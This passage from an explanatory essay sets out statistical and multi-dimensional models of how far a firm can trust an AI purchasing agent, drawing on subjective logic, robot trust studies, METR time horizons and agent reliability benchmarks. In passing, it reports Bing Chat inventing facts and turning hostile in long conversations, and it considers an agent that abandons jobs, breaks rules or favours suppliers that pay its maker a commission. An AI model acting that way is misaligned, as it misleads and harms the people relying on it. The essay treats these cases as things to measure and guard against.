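When the required success rate is high, the number of runs without a failure needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the acceptable failure rate, so cutting that rate by a factor of ten makes the trial ten times as long. If the agent got one change of bank details wrong, the firm would need about 4,700 changes in all, instead of about 3,000, to be 95% confident that the agent handles at least 99.9% of them correctly.

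A firm that changes two suppliers' details a week would take nearly 29 years to see 2,994 changes. By then it would have replaced the agent's model many times, so the early successes would be poor evidence about the current model. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this problem by multiplying old evidence by a forgetting factor. With the phone call and the test payment in place, the agent needs only 12 more clean changes to reach the 95% standard, which would take six weeks. For rare tasks with serious consequences, adding safeguards usually justifies reliance much faster than building a longer record.

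The invoice record also falls short of the standard, which requires the firm to be 95% sure. Its average of 0.97 is above the 0.95 threshold, but the firm can be only 89% sure that the agent's true reliability is above it too. Another 23 correct payments in a row would be enough to meet the standard. Whether the firm should wait for them depends on whether uncertainty is a reason to trust an agent less.

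### Whether uncertainty should lower trust

Many people feel that it is. Škorić and colleagues note that some users will deal with a party that has a high reputation from very few transactions, while others want more evidence, and they attribute the difference to attitudes to risk. But for a single job, the break-even rule gives no reason to wait. If the firm averages pG − (1 − p)L over every value that p might have, weighted by plausibility, the result is

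mG − (1 − m)L,

where m is the average of the curve. The width of the curve has dropped out. An agent with 8 successes out of 8 and one with 899 out of 998 are equally good bets for the next job, because each has a 0.9 chance of getting it right.

The shortness of a record still matters, but it has already lowered the average from 1.00, the raw success rate, to 0.90. The head of finance was right that eight successes are not many, but if she subtracts more from 0.90 for uncertainty, she counts the same weakness twice.

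Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change the result for a single job either. It raises a poor firm's threshold, but the chance of a loss is still 1 − m, however wide the curve is.

A dislike of unknown odds as such would change it. Jøsang illustrates this dislike with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second that they think it is more likely. In both cases, they pick the bet with known odds.

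Jøsang argues that these choices are rational once uncertainty is part of the opinion. He ranks opinions by probability first, and prefers the one with less uncertainty only when two probabilities are equal. Because this preference only breaks ties, it doesn't worsen results on average, so it is hard to object to. But it is also very weak, since an agent at 0.90 with a great deal of uncertainty still ranks above a thoroughly tested one at 0.89. Subjective logic therefore gives little support for counting a short record heavily against an agent.

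Uncertainty about an agent's reliability matters much more when a firm will rely on the agent repeatedly and can't stop partway. Over 100 jobs, an agent that has succeeded 8 times out of 8 and one that has succeeded 899 times out of 998 should each make about 10 mistakes on average. The chance of more than 20 mistakes is well under 1% for the agent with the longer record but 13% for the other, because if its true reliability is low, it will be low for all 100 jobs. A rich firm that cares only about the average could ignore this difference, but a firm that would go bankrupt after 20 mistakes should choose the agent with the longer record.

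Uncertainty about an agent may count in its favour if the firm can stop using it. For example, the firm might be considering two new agents to pay invoices, one with 8 correct payments out of 8 and the other with 899 out of 998. If a correct payment gains the firm £5 and a mistake loses it £95, either agent would lose the firm £5 per invoice on average, so it should not rely on either for even one unchecked payment. The second agent is almost certainly below the 95% reliability needed to break even, and will stay below it unless the agent is changed. But there is a 37% chance that the first is above 95%. If the firm could find out the first agent's true reliability in advance, and use it only if it was good enough, the agent would be worth about 99p per invoice on average. With 1,000 invoices to pay, the firm could sensibly spend several hundred pounds on testing it.

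The two agents are equally far from the threshold, but only one is worth testing. Coleman's observation that people look for more information when their estimate is close to the threshold therefore doesn't fully explain when testing is worthwhile. The same calculation for unattended changes of bank details gives only about 2p per change, because the agent has less than a 1% chance of being good enough and would save only £5 per change if it were. The firm would do better to spend the money on phone calls.

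### Where the starting point comes from

All these figures begin from a uniform prior, which treats an untested agent as equally likely to be hopeless, mediocre or perfect. That is seldom a fair summary of what the firm knows. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, give the example of a doctor meeting a new patient. To assume a 50% chance that the patient has some particular infection would be "totally inadequate" when statistics for the population are available. They recommend using the real base rate, and give the estimate as

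(r + aW) / (r + s + W),

where a is the base rate and W is the weight of the prior, measured in trials. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, this is the familiar formula.

The base rate matters more when the record is short. Suppose similar agents get 99% of bank-detail changes right. With the same record of eight changes, the purchasing agent's estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.998. The same base rate would raise its estimate for invoices only from 0.97 to 0.98. Jøsang suggests giving newcomers to a market the average reputation of its existing members, adjusted if the organisers want to make entry harder or easier. For AI agents, that average may be hard to find, and a figure from the company selling the agent deserves some suspicion. If the seller claimed a base rate of 0.999 and the firm believed it, the estimate would rise to 0.9998 and the agent would clear the threshold immediately.

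That last figure also shows a problem with the weight, because eight clean changes are far too few to justify cutting the estimated failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Jøsang and colleagues argue that a weight of 2 gives intuitive results for any amount of evidence when a task has two outcomes. They also warn against heavy priors. With 100 possible outcomes and a weight of 100, seeing the same outcome 100 times in a row would raise its probability to only about one half. For such cases, they propose a weight that starts at the number of outcomes and falls quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives.

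The defence works well when the base rate is near one half, but a weight of 2 is too small when failures are rare. If the firm had good reason to believe in a base rate of 0.999, it might give that belief the weight of 2,000 trials, and eight successes would then barely change the estimate. Statisticians have argued about neutral priors for decades, and keeping the formula's a = 0.5 and W = 2 is also a choice of prior. The firm can at least try several. Under any of the priors above, it would still let the agent pay invoices, but its decision about unattended changes of bank details depends almost entirely on which prior it picks.

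### Disputes over combining opinions

Subjective logic also has rules for calculating with opinions, some of which have attracted heavy criticism. The most important of these is the consensus rule, which merges two parties' opinions about the same thing. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, call its construction illogical. In the older theory of belief functions, on which Jøsang drew, two sources that both believe something reinforce each other, and the product of their beliefs is included directly in the combined belief. The consensus rule leaves that product out, so Dezert and colleagues say it treats agreement as conflict.

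Jøsang's reason for the consensus rule was that the merged opinion should be the one a single observer would hold after seeing everything both parties saw. Suppose two clerks each checked half of the agent's payments and each found 49 correct and 1 wrong. Each clerk's opinion is about (0.94, 0.02, 0.04). The rule merges the two into (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), which is exactly the opinion for 98 correct and 2 wrong. Belief has risen and uncertainty has halved, so agreement does count. Škorić and colleagues criticize subjective logic for its separate rule for discounting other parties' reports, but they accept the consensus rule because it amounts to adding up evidence.

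The objection from Dezert and colleagues is therefore weak when opinions come from counts. It is stronger when an expert simply states a belief of 0.8, because there may be no counts to add. They also found that Jøsang had changed the conversion between opinions and Beta curves. The opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2) stands for four successes under the 1997 version and eight under the later one. Neither convention is wrong, but two agents using different ones would misread each other's evidence by a factor of two.

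With more than two sources, some rules for merging opinions give different results depending on the order in which the opinions are merged. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) provides versions of these rules that merge all the sources at once. It also corrects earlier formulas for two other rules, including the one for accumulating evidence. A firm that stores counts of evidence can avoid most of these problems by adding up the counts and converting the total into an opinion.

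When a job needs two different things to go right, subjective logic multiplies the beliefs about them instead of adding counts. If the agent has to change a supplier's bank details and then pay an invoice, the result is an opinion of about (0.77, 0.02, 0.21), with a probability of 0.87. The probability is correct if the two steps are independent, but the spread around it is only approximate. Jøsang acknowledged the discrepancy, listed several possible causes, including flaws in his own rule, and left the matter to future research. The error is largest when there is no evidence, and it seems minor compared with the effect of the choice of prior.

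### Trials that are not independent

The Beta curve rests on the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next, as with tosses of a bent coin. Jøsang and Ismail assume independence when combining feedback, and explain that nobody should count the same feedback twice. The assumption can fail in a less obvious way for software, because an agent that handles one case correctly will often handle every similar case correctly, for the same reason.

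Suppose all eight changes of bank details came from one supplier with many branches, which sends the same form each time. The agent may have shown only that it can read that form. If the eight successes count as only one, the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The right figure is probably between the two, but the firm can't tell where unless it records what kind of request each change involved.

Failures can also cluster. If both wrong payments came from the same supplier's badly scanned invoices, then 0.97 is too low for the other suppliers and much too high for that one. Splitting the record by type of invoice would fix this but would leave less evidence for each type.

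Fraud breaks the assumption more seriously, because a thief looks for the kind of request that the agent gets wrong and sends more of those, rather than sending requests at random. The firm could run 3,000 simulated changes of bank details overnight and get the clean record that the formula requires. But if none of the tests included a convincing forged email, the firm would have no evidence about the request most likely to cost it £4,995.

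## How trust carries from one task to another

A firm rarely has a long record for the exact task it is about to delegate. The purchasing agent has never received a convincing forged email, and even an ordinary invoice differs from earlier ones in its amount, layout or sender. Every estimate so far has depended on someone deciding which past tasks were similar enough to count. In 1994 Marsh proposed one of the first computer models of trust. It kept a separate trust value for each situation, which he called "situational trust", but someone still has to decide which tasks belong to the same situation.

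### Contexts that are too broad or too narrow

If the firm keeps a single record for payments and bank details, the agent has been right 106 times out of 108, and its estimate is 107/110, or 0.973. Its estimate for bank details alone was 0.90, which is below the threshold of 0.927 that applies when the firm phones the supplier, so the firm also sends a small test payment. The firm would skip that payment if it used the pooled estimate, which is above the threshold.

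A pooled record can also hide a sharp decline on one task. If the agent gets its next eight changes of bank details wrong, the separate record becomes 8 out of 16 and the estimate falls to 0.50. The pooled record becomes 106 out of 116, with an estimate of 0.907. That is below the 0.95 required for invoices but above the 0.867 required for bank details with both safeguards. A firm using the pooled record would therefore stop the agent from handling invoices, which it does well, and let it keep changing bank details, even though it got the last eight wrong.

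Dividing the record too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose the 100 invoices came from ten suppliers, ten from each, and both mistakes involved the same supplier. Nine suppliers have a clean record of 10 out of 10, so the estimate for each is 11/12, or 0.917. The tenth has 8 out of 10, so its estimate is 0.75. The agent qualified to pay invoices on its combined record, but it doesn't qualify for any single supplier. This is because the estimate adds one imaginary failure to each record, so the ten records contain ten imaginary failures and only two real ones.

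A single split would work better here. If the firm separates only the supplier with the two mistakes, the agent has 90 correct payments out of 90 for the others, and an estimate of 0.989. But the firm should be careful about splitting a record after seeing the results. Two chance mistakes will always have something in common, such as a supplier, a weekday or a currency, and setting that group aside makes the rest of the record look better than it is. The split is easier to defend if someone could have given a reason for it beforehand, such as that supplier's bad scans.

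### Borrowing evidence at a discount

Statisticians have a compromise called partial pooling, in which evidence from one task counts towards a related task, but for less. The simplest version multiplies the other task's counts by a weight w between 0 and 1. If the agent has r successes and s failures at the task in question, and r′ and s′ at the related one, the estimate is

(r + wr′ + 1) / (r + s + w(r′ + s′) + 2).

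For bank details, with invoices as the related task, the results are as follows.

| Weight of one invoice | Estimate for bank details |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate records) | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.907 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 |
| 1 (one record) | 0.973 |

The estimate passes 0.927, the threshold with a phone call, when an invoice is given slightly more than a twentieth of the weight of a change of bank details. Whether the firm needs the test payment therefore depends on this weight, which nobody has measured. No weight brings the estimate close to the 0.999 the agent would need to work unattended.

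A fixed weight goes wrong when the other record is very long. At a weight of 0.1, 10,000 invoices would count as 1,000 changes of bank details, although the ten-thousandth invoice teaches the firm almost nothing about bank details that it had not learned from the first thousand. A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the agent's reliability at each task as a draw from a common distribution. The average across tasks then serves as the base rate, and its weight depends on how much the tasks differ. If the average is a and the variance between tasks is v, and the distribution is a Beta, the average is worth

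W = a(1 − a)/v − 1

trials. Suppose the agent's average across many tasks is 0.97. If its reliability at individual tasks typically strays from that by only 0.01, the average is worth about 290 trials, and eight clean changes of bank details hardly move it. If it typically strays by 0.1, the average is worth about two trials, and the eight changes matter more. A firm with counts for twenty tasks could estimate the variance. With counts for only two, it has to guess.

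Both versions also assume that the tasks are alike in whatever causes failures. Paying an invoice and changing an account number both involve reading a supplier's email, so skill at reading probably carries over. Resistance to fraud may not, because a thief has much more to gain from changing the account number. The firm therefore needs a way to represent what tasks have in common, and roboticists have proposed two.

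### Trust as a function over tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how people generalise trust from one task to another. The study recruited 32 people through advertisements, including flyers on a university campus. They watched a real robot that fetched objects and moved around a mock apartment, and a simulated car that parked and drove in virtual reality. In each setting, participants sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty, then rated their trust in the robot for three of them on a seven-point scale. They next watched it succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, and rated their trust for the original three again.

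People generalised mainly within a type of task. After the household demonstrations, their trust in an unseen task of the same type differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in the task they had watched. For a task of a different type, the average difference was 1.78 points. The demonstrations still shifted trust in the other type, but by less. A participant who had seen the robot pick up a plastic bottle trusted it with a can of crisps because the shapes were similar.

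Trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among participants who had watched the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the observed one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. After participants saw the robot fail, distrust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant. Both patterns make sense, because an agent that can resolve a disputed invoice can probably pay a simple one, while paying a simple one is weak evidence that it can resolve a dispute.

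Soh and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the robot. The scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the ones participants had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. Answers to a general question about trust seem to depend mostly on what people have just seen.

To model these results, Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function that gives each task a value between 0 and 1. They use an existing table of word meanings to turn each task's description into a list of 50 numbers. They then learn from the ratings which combinations of those numbers matter. This makes each task a point in a space with few dimensions, and the similarity between two tasks falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between their points grows.

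One of their models, a Gaussian process, uses Bayes' theorem to update trust in every task at once. It keeps an underlying score for each task and converts the scores into probabilities at the end. In the simplest version, a first success raises the observed task's score, and it raises another task's score by that amount multiplied by the similarity between the two tasks. If the similarity is 0.8, four-fifths of the change carries over. Partial pooling works similarly, but here the model learns the weights instead of the firm guessing them.

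Similarity is symmetrical, so it can't by itself explain why trust spreads more readily to easier tasks. Soh and colleagues account for this difference by starting the model with imaginary past successes and failures at particular points in the space, which make some tasks look hard from the outset. These work like the imaginary success and failure in the Beta estimate, except that the model learns their positions.

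Their best all-round model, which added a small neural network to the Gaussian process, predicted new participants' ratings with an average error of 0.158 for household tasks and 0.172 for driving, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a single trust score for all tasks had errors of 0.182 and 0.208. The advantage was larger for tasks missing from the training data, where the best all-round model had errors of 0.156 and 0.163, compared with 0.195 and 0.222 for the single-score model.

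The model's weak point is how it measures similarity between tasks. After the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". But it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". A firm that used word similarity for its purchasing agent could make the same mistake, because "change the supplier's bank details" and "change the supplier's postal address" have almost the same wording.

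The study also measured what people believe, which may differ from what the robot can do. The participants were about 24 years old on average, saw only two demonstrations in each setting and had nothing at stake. A firm could estimate its agent's reliability by fitting the same kind of function to the agent's actual successes and failures, but it would need results from many kinds of task before the learned similarities meant much.

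### Matching capabilities to requirements

The second proposal, the bi-directional trust model, uses a list of capabilities instead of similarity between tasks. For each capability, such as reading documents or spotting fraud, the trustee has a level between 0 and 1, and each task has a minimum requirement on the same scale. The trustor doesn't know the trustee's levels, so it keeps a range of plausible values for each. Its trust in the trustee for a task is the probability that the trustee meets the task's requirement on every capability. These requirements are specific to each task, unlike aspects of reliability such as consistency, which matter for almost any task.

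In the version for machine trustors, every level between a lower bound l and an upper bound u is equally likely. The probability of meeting a requirement q is 1 if q is at or below l, and 0 if it is at or above u. In between, it is

(u − q) / (u − l).

The model multiplies these probabilities together, which assumes that the capabilities are independent. Suppose someone at the firm assigns these requirements.

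| Task | Reading | Spotting fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a routine invoice | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Making a genuine change of bank details | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Refusing a clumsy forgery | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Refusing a convincing forgery | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Before any evidence, the agent's ranges for reading and spotting fraud both run from 0 to 1. When the agent pays an invoice correctly, the lower bounds rise to 0.6 for reading and 0.2 for spotting fraud. It now meets both requirements for a genuine change of bank details, so trust in that task is 1. For a convincing forgery, the probability that it meets the requirement is 1 for reading and (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25, for spotting fraud, so trust in that task is 0.25.

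After eight genuine changes of bank details, trust in the agent to handle a convincing forgery is still 0.25, because none of those requests required an ability to spot fraud above 0.2. If the firm then tests the agent with a clumsy forgery and the agent refuses it, the lower bound on its ability to spot fraud rises to 0.6, and trust in it to handle a convincing forgery doubles to 0.5.

The updating rule handles failure badly, though. Suppose the agent then pays the wrong amount because it misread a scan. The rule uses only the fact that a task requiring 0.6 and 0.2 has failed, so it revises both capabilities. The lower bound for spotting fraud drops back to 0.2 and trust in handling a convincing forgery returns to 0.25, which erases the evidence from the fraud test because of a misread scan. People avoid this by asking why something failed, and Castelfranchi and Falcone said a bare probability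 leaves out that sort of information.

A single success also sets trust in every equally easy task to exactly 1, which is far too high for a task with a threshold of 0.999. The model also has a slower method, which fits the bounds to success rates over a long record. This method would suit the firm better because it could take account of two failures in a hundred.

They tested a smoother version, meant for human trustors, with 284 people online. The participants rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required of an automated car, watched videos of the car attempting three of them, and rated their trust in it for the fourth. The model's average error was 0.196, compared with 0.220 for a version of Soh and colleagues' Gaussian process and 0.280 for a single-score model. Task requirements seem to be a better guide than word similarity, and they would easily cover a trip to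 the moon. But somebody has to supply them, and the developers acknowledge that inconsistent ratings may have hurt the model's predictions. They tested the version for machine trustors only in simulations, with made-up tasks and a trustee whose capabilities never changed.

The model is called bi-directional because the trustor can be a machine and the trustee a person. Researchers at Delft University of Technology also study this "artificial trust" in teams of people and machines, where the term means a machine's trust in another agent. They argue that a machine needs an appropriate level of trust in its human teammates to make informed decisions for the team. If the purchasing agent has to send a suspicious request to one of two clerks, it needs information about which one is better at spotting forgeries, because the faster clerk may be the wrong choice. For human trustees, the list of capabilities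 may also need to include honesty. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of machines' trust alongside models of people's.

### Reputation by topic

Marketplaces for AI agents face the same problem on a larger scale, because a buyer may find that an agent has a long record in other kinds of work but none in the job at hand. Two designs from 2026 give agents a separate reputation for each kind of work.

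*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, in which a page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. TrustFlow replaces the score with a vector of 384 numbers. The vector's direction represents what an agent is good at, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has. When one agent calls on another, it passes on some of its reputation, and the topic of the interaction determines which part.

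Suppose an agent's reputation vector has two dimensions, 0.9 for invoices and 0.1 for fraud checks. In the variant that Seliuchenko calls projection, when this agent hires another, it passes on reputation only for the task it is hiring for, up to 0.9 for paying invoices or up to 0.1 for a fraud check. A damping factor of 0.85 shrinks the reputation at each step, which guarantees that repeated rounds of the calculation settle on a single answer. To find an agent for a job, a buyer describes the job in words, and the system compares the description with each agent's vector.

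Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 invented agents in eight fields, with ten search queries. On average, 78% of the top five results worked in the right field. Four kinds of attempted ranking manipulation lowered this share by at most four percentage points. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of variant. With projection, raising the number of interactions with a known topic from 70 to 156 improved precision from 68% to 78%.

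The test also compared eight fixed fields with the continuous space. With only the 70 known interactions, the fixed fields did slightly better, at 74% against 68% to 72%. Adding 612 interactions whose topics the system had to guess raised the continuous space to 78%, while the fixed fields could not use them. But these figures measure only whether the search found agents from the right field. An incompetent accountant would count as a correct result for an accounting query, so the test provides little evidence of how well the agents would do the job.

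*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter separation. Each agent has a "reputation card" for each kind of work, and only the card that matches the task counts. The card also records how recent each result is and how rigorously it was checked, so that an expert's review counts for more than an automated scan. A policy engine uses the card to decide which jobs the agent gets, what it may access and how closely to verify its work. The paper describes the design and a worked scenario but reports no experiments.

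In their scenario, a buyer needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security tasks that only an automated scanner checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 expert-reviewed security audits at 85%. The second agent looks better on the cards, although the first would have the higher overall score.

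The cards seem to give the right answer, although Chishti and colleagues go too far in treating success in one field as no evidence of success in another. Debugging and auditing both require an agent to understand code. But simple partial pooling would do worse here. If each debugging task counted as a twentieth of an audit, the first agent's debugging alone would give it an estimate of 0.89 for audits, while the second agent's 30 audits give it about 0.83. This comparison is unfair because finding an exploitable flaw is probably harder than fixing a known bug, so 92% at debugging may be less impressive than 85% at auditing. Any scheme that borrows evidence between tasks has to correct for difficulty, as both robot models are meant to do.

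Keeping a separate record for each task also puts agents at a disadvantage when they start a new kind of work. An excellent debugger has no record as an auditor, so it has to take small jobs or put up more collateral until it builds one. That is reasonable for a $10 million audit, but for drafting emails it would waste a good deal of useful evidence from the agent's debugging work.

### Task length as part of the context

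The length of a task is easy to overlook, because a short job and a long one may have the same name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how task length affects a model's success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's results that gives the probability of success for tasks of any length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both horizons are measured in the time a person would need, and the model usually works faster.

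A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as of late 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

| Model | 50% | 80% | 95% (extrapolated) |
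|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | about 4 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 2 min |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could, but at 80% there was almost no difference. The last column extends a logistic curve, plotted against the logarithm of task length, through each model's two published figures. GPT-5's apparent lead in that column is probably noise, but the drop in both models' horizons is large. The purchasing agent needs to be right 95% of the time to pay invoices, and a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours may meet that standard only on tasks that take a few minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

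The method works less well on newer models. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over the years, although they diverged between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

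The horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) reported that when it expanded its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, although neither model had changed. Applying these changes to the 50% figures above cuts the newer model's lead from 2.1 times to about 1.5 times. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the rate of growth. A buyer can therefore rely on the trend more safely than on any particular number of hours.

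An agent's reliability also depends on the kind of task, not just its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, coding agents working unaided completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The kind of work made a bigger difference. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

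An agent's record may carry over least well to work that is hard to check. METR's November tests included some tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons from tidy tests greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so it is hard to dispute that these horizons overstate real-world ability to some degree. But real work also includes many short, tidy jobs, such as paying a routine invoice.

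An agent's chance of success can vary widely even among tasks of the same length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate, near one half, described its chances on only some of the tasks. METR runs each task six times to measure this, and a firm could do the same with copies of old invoices. If the agent gets one supplier's invoices right every time and another's wrong every time, the firm should track its performance on each supplier separately.

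## Several dimensions of trustworthiness and what one score loses

Two agents that each pay 97% of invoices correctly can differ in why they fail, whether they ask the clerk when an amount looks odd, and how much their mistakes cost. Researchers have therefore divided trustworthiness into parts, but anyone choosing an agent then has to work out how to combine them.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

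The best-known division of trustworthiness comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, names three qualities that lead one party to see another as trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

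Castelfranchi and Falcone start from what the trustor has to believe. The trustee must be able to do the job (competence) and must actually be going to do it (willingness), which means both intending to do it and persisting until it is done. The circumstances also have to allow success, which they call opportunity. They measure the strength of each belief between 0 and 1 and multiply:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence.

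Suppose the head of finance gives the purchasing agent scores of 0.99, 0.98, 1 and 0.9 for a long job, such as reconciling a year of invoices. The product is 0.87. Raising the ability score from 0.98 to 1 would increase the product only to 0.89, while raising the 0.9 for not abandoning the job to 1 would increase it to 0.97, so she knows to work on abandonment first. The formula assumes that the four scores are independent, which is doubtful, since an agent is probably most likely to abandon the jobs it finds hardest.

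For an AI agent, some of these qualities are much easier to observe than others.

| Quality | What it means for the purchasing agent | What the firm can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, competence | Reads invoices and pays the right amount | Success rate on past and test invoices |
| Integrity | Keeps to rules, such as phoning before new bank details go live | Breaches in its logs |
| Willingness, persistence | Does the job as instructed and finishes it | Refusals, abandoned jobs, drift in long sessions |
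| Benevolence | Serves the firm even when its maker would profit from something else | Choices between equally good suppliers |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recount a case in which an AI system lacked persistence. Soon after its launch, Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and turned hostile during long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

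Benevolence is the hardest to assess, because nobody can observe an agent's motives and it may have none. But the firm can test whose interests the agent serves. If the agent's maker earns a commission from certain suppliers, the firm could give the agent pairs of equivalent quotes and count how often it picks the supplier that pays the commission. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise against relying on an agent's good character at all. They accept that training can encourage good conduct, but they would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its permissions like those of an untrusted account.

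Castelfranchi and Falcone also list a belief that the trustee is confident it can do the job, since it is difficult to trust someone who doesn't trust himself. An agent that was sure of everything would meet this condition, but the firm needs one that is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues have a way to measure this.

### Four dimensions of reliability

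Rabanser and colleagues take their dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how rarely it does harm and how mild that harm is. They avoid the word "trustworthiness", which in AI research also covers matters such as fairness and privacy. They also leave out deliberate attacks, so an agent with a high score may still be fooled by a forged email.

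They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

The agent attempted each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults in its tools. After each task, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, searched the logs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check a customer's identity.

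The results consist of twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard by the same team, shows each model's averages across the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | Lowest to highest of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
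| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance with rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

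If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The metric averages the scores for all tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents each get 60% of test invoices right. One always succeeds with the same six invoices out of ten and always fails with the other four, so it scores 1, and the firm can give those four to the clerk. The other succeeds three times out of five with every invoice. It scores 0.04, and the firm doesn't know which payments to check.

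An early version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, a mistake that four readers independently pointed out. The corrected version describes only the five runs that took place, which is a small sample. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but would get about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance.

For calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. If group b contains n_b of the N tasks, with average confidence c_b and actual success rate y_b, calibration is

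1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|.

Suppose the purchasing agent is 90% confident about each of 50 invoices and gets 40 right, and is 60% confident about each of another 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 on the first 50 and matches it on the rest. The average gap is 0.05, so the agent scores 0.95.

An agent that is 97% confident about every invoice and gets 97% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which invoices to check. Discrimination measures how often a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination and serves as the overall score for predictability.

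Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task that has one, the worst violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the mildness score is 1 minus the average. The safety score is then

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − mildness).

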